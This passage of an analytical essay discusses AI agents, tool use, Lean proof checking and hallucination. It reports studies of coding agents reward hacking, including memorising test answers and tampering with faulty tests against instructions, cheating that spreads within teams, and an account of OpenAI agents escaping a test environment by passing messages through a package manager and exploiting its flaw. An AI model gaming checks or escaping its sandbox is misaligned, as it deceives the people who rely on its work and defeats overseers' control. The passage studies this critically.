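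Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Task size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check. That label is too broad, because an agent that builds two features correctly but fails to make them work together may just have written a bad program. The label does fit other cases, such as an agent that was asked to build a compiler and produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorized answers. In both kinds of case, the person who ordered the software gets a program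 that passes its tests but doesn't work.

### When the test itself is wrong

The calculation above also assumed that a check lets through a fixed share of wrong attempts, but an agent that can see the check can look for wrong attempts that pass. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Each agent could list, read and write files, run the tests and submit its work. The instructions told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent that did either to make the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

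When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, and the harness automatically labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 percent of the team agents cheated, even though the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. He gave the sentence to agents working alone, and 30 out of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions for teams with an empty record, 4 out of 68 agents cheated.

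The faulty test was deterministic in Thompson's sense because, like the Pentium's division table, it gave the same wrong result every time. In one experiment, Vaid had another language model review the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A probabilistic reviewer that read the code did far better than a fixed rule that compared outputs with a wrong number. Rejection did not fully stop the cheating from spreading, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheats cheated anyway.

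These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem was impossible to pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. He also used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, for the first 14 experiments. When he tried others, the pattern held for every OpenAI model but not for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

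### Where an agent's goals come from

*MKBHDs For Everything* also asks who tells the AI what to do. Thompson took his answer from Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the brain he had used in the plugin essay. Hawkins compares a model of the world to a map. A general can use the map to plan an attack and a trader to plan a route, but the map has no goals of its own. Thompson had hoped in 2023 that this was true of language models, and in 2024 he wrote that they "do not have goals or values or drive".

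The 2024 article offers no new evidence for the change. It begins the sentence with "To the extent this is an analogy to AI", but Thompson omitted those words when he quoted himself in *Agents Over Bubbles*. In September 2026, he wrote in *Write Things Down* that there is "no evidence, theoretical or anecdotal" of agents having volition or intrinsic motivation.

Anthropic has examined incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Thompson wrote about a similar incident at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a test environment and got into another company's systems. He wrote that OpenAI gave the agents a goal but did not tell them what not to do. He saw their surprising behavior as evidence that the people who set the task had not thought it through.

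People set the tasks in both companies' tests, so Thompson's explanation accounts for what the agents were trying to do, but it accounts less well for how they did it. Vaid's agents had a clear instruction not to cheat, and many cheated anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed the same instruction, so the difference must lie largely in the models, and Vaid suggests that their training may partly explain it. Thompson could answer that people also design the training. But then a model comes with tendencies that its user did not choose and may not know about, which makes it a poor match for Hawkins's map. A strong tendency to get the test passed is enough to cause trouble, even if the agent has no desires of its own.

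The harm a model's mistake can do depends on the tool it uses. When a model asks Wolfram|Alpha for the distance to Tokyo, the worst result is usually a false statement that a reader can check. A tool that sends an email or deletes a file changes something outside the conversation, perhaps before anyone has read the model's output. Thompson's principle that computers do exactly what they are told is reassuring for arithmetic, but it also means that a computer will carry out a mistaken order to delete a folder.

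It isn't always obvious beforehand which tools let an agent act. In an account that Stratechery quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the OpenAI agents had access to a package manager, a service that supplies software components. He says they used it to leave messages for one another, and then found a flaw in it that let them reach the internet.

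## What models can do without the tools: evidence from mathematics and factual questions

In 2023, GPT-4 failed about three-quarters of Davis's tedious numerical problems even with Wolfram|Alpha. Three years later, language models were earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and it was no longer obvious that they needed the tools Thompson wanted to give them. Mathematics and factual questions need separate answers, because a model can work out a proof from what it already knows but can't work out a fact it never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

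### Perfect scores at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have to prove their answers. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said that its model worked in ordinary language from the problem to the finished proof.

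In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, and Huawei's system, Celia, both scored all 42 points, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help, but a model could run a program without breaking that rule, and InternetUA does not report whether either system could run one. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42.

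The 2025 results are therefore the clearer evidence of what a model can do alone, even though the scores were lower. They don't show that models no longer needed calculators, because the hard part of an Olympiad problem is finding the argument, which rarely involves much arithmetic. Leading models of the same year still made mistakes when Bie and colleagues asked them to add 20-digit numbers.

### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

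Human graders can read every solution that a model submits to the IMO. Mathematicians had far more to check on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

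About 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by rule. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

Rewriting −(*a* − *b*) as −*a* − *b* is a simple sign error. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 2, the first expression is −3 and the second is −7. A tired reader can miss this in a long manuscript. Lean would reject the step because no rule of algebra allows it, so it would not have accepted a complete Lean version of the withdrawn argument with the error in it.

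The withdrawals are still only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable as a group. All three were withdrawn because of the same error, so they count as one failure. More than half the papers had no code, so that failure would probably have been among them even if Lean made no difference.

### From finding the answer to certifying it

When ChatGPT used the plugin, Wolfram|Alpha found the distance to Tokyo and ChatGPT passed it on. Lean is a proof checker, so the model has to find the proof itself, and Lean accepts or rejects it. The model can guess and abandon many attempts along the way, because how it found the proof doesn't affect whether the steps follow from one another.

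This weakens Wolfram's claim that machine learning is the wrong method for "things that have to be perfect". A neural network can write a proof that meets that standard if something else checks it. In November 2026, for example, a proof consisting of 17 million lines of AI-assisted code settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Madhavapeddy (2026) notes in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that the proof passed its checks before any human understood how it works.

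After OpenAI's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". If so, models can often find a proof without Lean. But as models improve and produce proofs faster, human experts are less able to read them all, so Lean becomes more useful as a checker.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

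Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it can't check that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena gives the example of a short, faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

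A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the code required *a*, *b* and *c* to be odd. The statement would then be easy to prove, because *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* would be the sum of two odd numbers, which is even, and *cⁿ* would be odd. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and anyone who didn't read the statement might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

The statement is sometimes hard to read. The company Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general family. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved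 it. The proof is good evidence that the statement has no mistake that makes the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

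Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean is also software that people wrote, and in 2026 its developers reported a soundness bug. This kind of fault can let a checker accept a false proof, as the Pentium's faulty table let it return a wrong quotient.

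### Why models guess

A proof checker can't verify a fact such as the number of sheep in Turkey, and a model that has neither learned the figure nor looked it up should answer that it doesn't know. In OpenAI's September 2025 paper on hallucination, Adam Kalai and three co-authors explain why models so often guess instead.

They begin with a model fresh from the first phase of training. Imagine using its probabilities to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, into valid and invalid. A model that produced only true answers would also be good at this sorting, so trouble with sorting implies trouble with answering. The researchers prove that, roughly,

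rate of false answers ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

A model that missorts 10 percent of the statements should therefore give false answers at least about 20 percent of the time. This approximation holds when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do with birthdays, and when the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right.

The proof implies that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from the sample.

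The second phase of training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests on which developers compete discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and his co-authors looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The nine included Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects.

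They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right would then expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 70 percent sure would lose 2 points on average by answering and should decline, while one that is 95 percent sure would gain half a point.

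This can work only if the model has some measure of how likely its answers are to be right. GPT-4 had one, at least on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities were well calibrated after the first phase of training but less so after the second, which suggests that further training can make an existing measure less reliable.

### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Some researchers think that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's paper offers a counterexample, an imaginary machine that fits Thompson's case for deterministic tools. The machine has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood as long as the database is correct.

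A model that answers only from a database and a calculator avoids wrong answers by refusing all other questions. Thompson's account of the plugin included no such refusals. If Wolfram|Alpha had no revenue figure for a company, ChatGPT could still make one up. Several studies have found that web search reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing convincing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

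A model that refuses nearly every question would be a poor assistant, so developers have to balance coverage against honesty. Martin Fowler wrote in *Fragments* in October 2026 that Google's latest model "knows less, but pretends less". On a test with the usual scoring, that model would lose points for the questions it couldn't answer and get no credit for saying so.

### Evans and the elevator operators

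In *Are better models better?*, published in January 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans described asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census counted 21,982, but ChatGPT gave a wrong number. When Evans told it to use the census, it gave a different wrong number and linked to the correct document. It still failed after he uploaded the document and explained where to look.

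Evans concluded that these models "approximate". He argued that a better model approximates more closely, but that this still isn't the same as giving the correct answer. He had described the same problem a year after ChatGPT's release in *Unbundling AI*, where the chatbot's biography of him named the right kind of university but not the one he attended.

The elevator question also complicates Thompson's case. ChatGPT had the correct source and misread it, so access to the data was not enough. A database query for the same figure would have returned 21,982, but someone would first have had to turn the census tables into a database.

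Evans's argument is less convincing as a claim about the general limits of better models. An answer of 21,982 is correct if it matches the census, however the model arrived at it, just as a proof is valid even if a neural network found it by trial and error. His stronger complaint was that he couldn't tell whether the answer was right "without doing all the work myself anyway". How much work that takes depends on the question and on what the model provides with its answer. If ChatGPT had also given the page and row, Evans could have checked the number in seconds.

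Evans also asked Claude the question, and it said it would probably hallucinate and refused to try. He thought this turned a weakness into a strength. He wrote that models are bad at identifying a particular answer as wrong but very good at predicting when they would probably be wrong. Kalai and his co-authors want tests to reward this kind of refusal.

### The case for fewer tools

Evans also set out the case against his own view. Models might reach 99.99 percent accuracy, and then it may not matter whether they "understand" anything. If they could generalize completely, nobody would need the separate products that companies were building around them.

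Many tools of 2023 made up for reasoning that models couldn't yet do, and a few have since become less necessary. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. A short program would have fixed this, but the related model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 1 by spelling out the word and checking each letter. Reasoning also helped on Davis's numerical problems, where o1-preview did far better by itself than GPT-4 had with either plugin.

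An error rate of 0.01 percent is low enough for most conversations, but a company that used a model with that error rate to total each of a million invoices would get about 100 wrong. If each step of a 10,000-step calculation has an independent 0.01 percent chance of error, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A model that checks its own work could do better. But even a model that never made a mistake would use billions of operations per token to do sums that a processor can do with very little computation, so using a calculator would still be more efficient.

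Better reasoning also can't supply information the model has never received, such as this morning's invoices, so this part of Thompson's argument does not depend on models being bad at anything.

### Software around the model, or the model around software

Evans asked whether models should control conventional software or the other way round. When he wrote, most companies were putting the model inside ordinary software. A program might send each customer's letter to a model, accept only one of five categories in reply, and pass anything else to staff. He compared this to putting a horse in harness, with blinkers and reins. The alternative was to put the model in control and have it choose which queries to run in a company's business software, such as SAP. ChatGPT's plugins worked this second way, and so do agents.

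Evans left the question open, and the mathematical results suggest that control can be divided between the model and fixed software. A model writing a Lean proof chooses which approach to try and which intermediate results to prove, and the software only checks whether the proof is valid. The model can have a great deal of freedom at little risk, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

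Few office tasks have a check that good, but companies can divide decisions in a similar way. A shop could let a model read a complaint, find the order and propose a refund, while ordinary software blocks any refund larger than the amount the customer spent.
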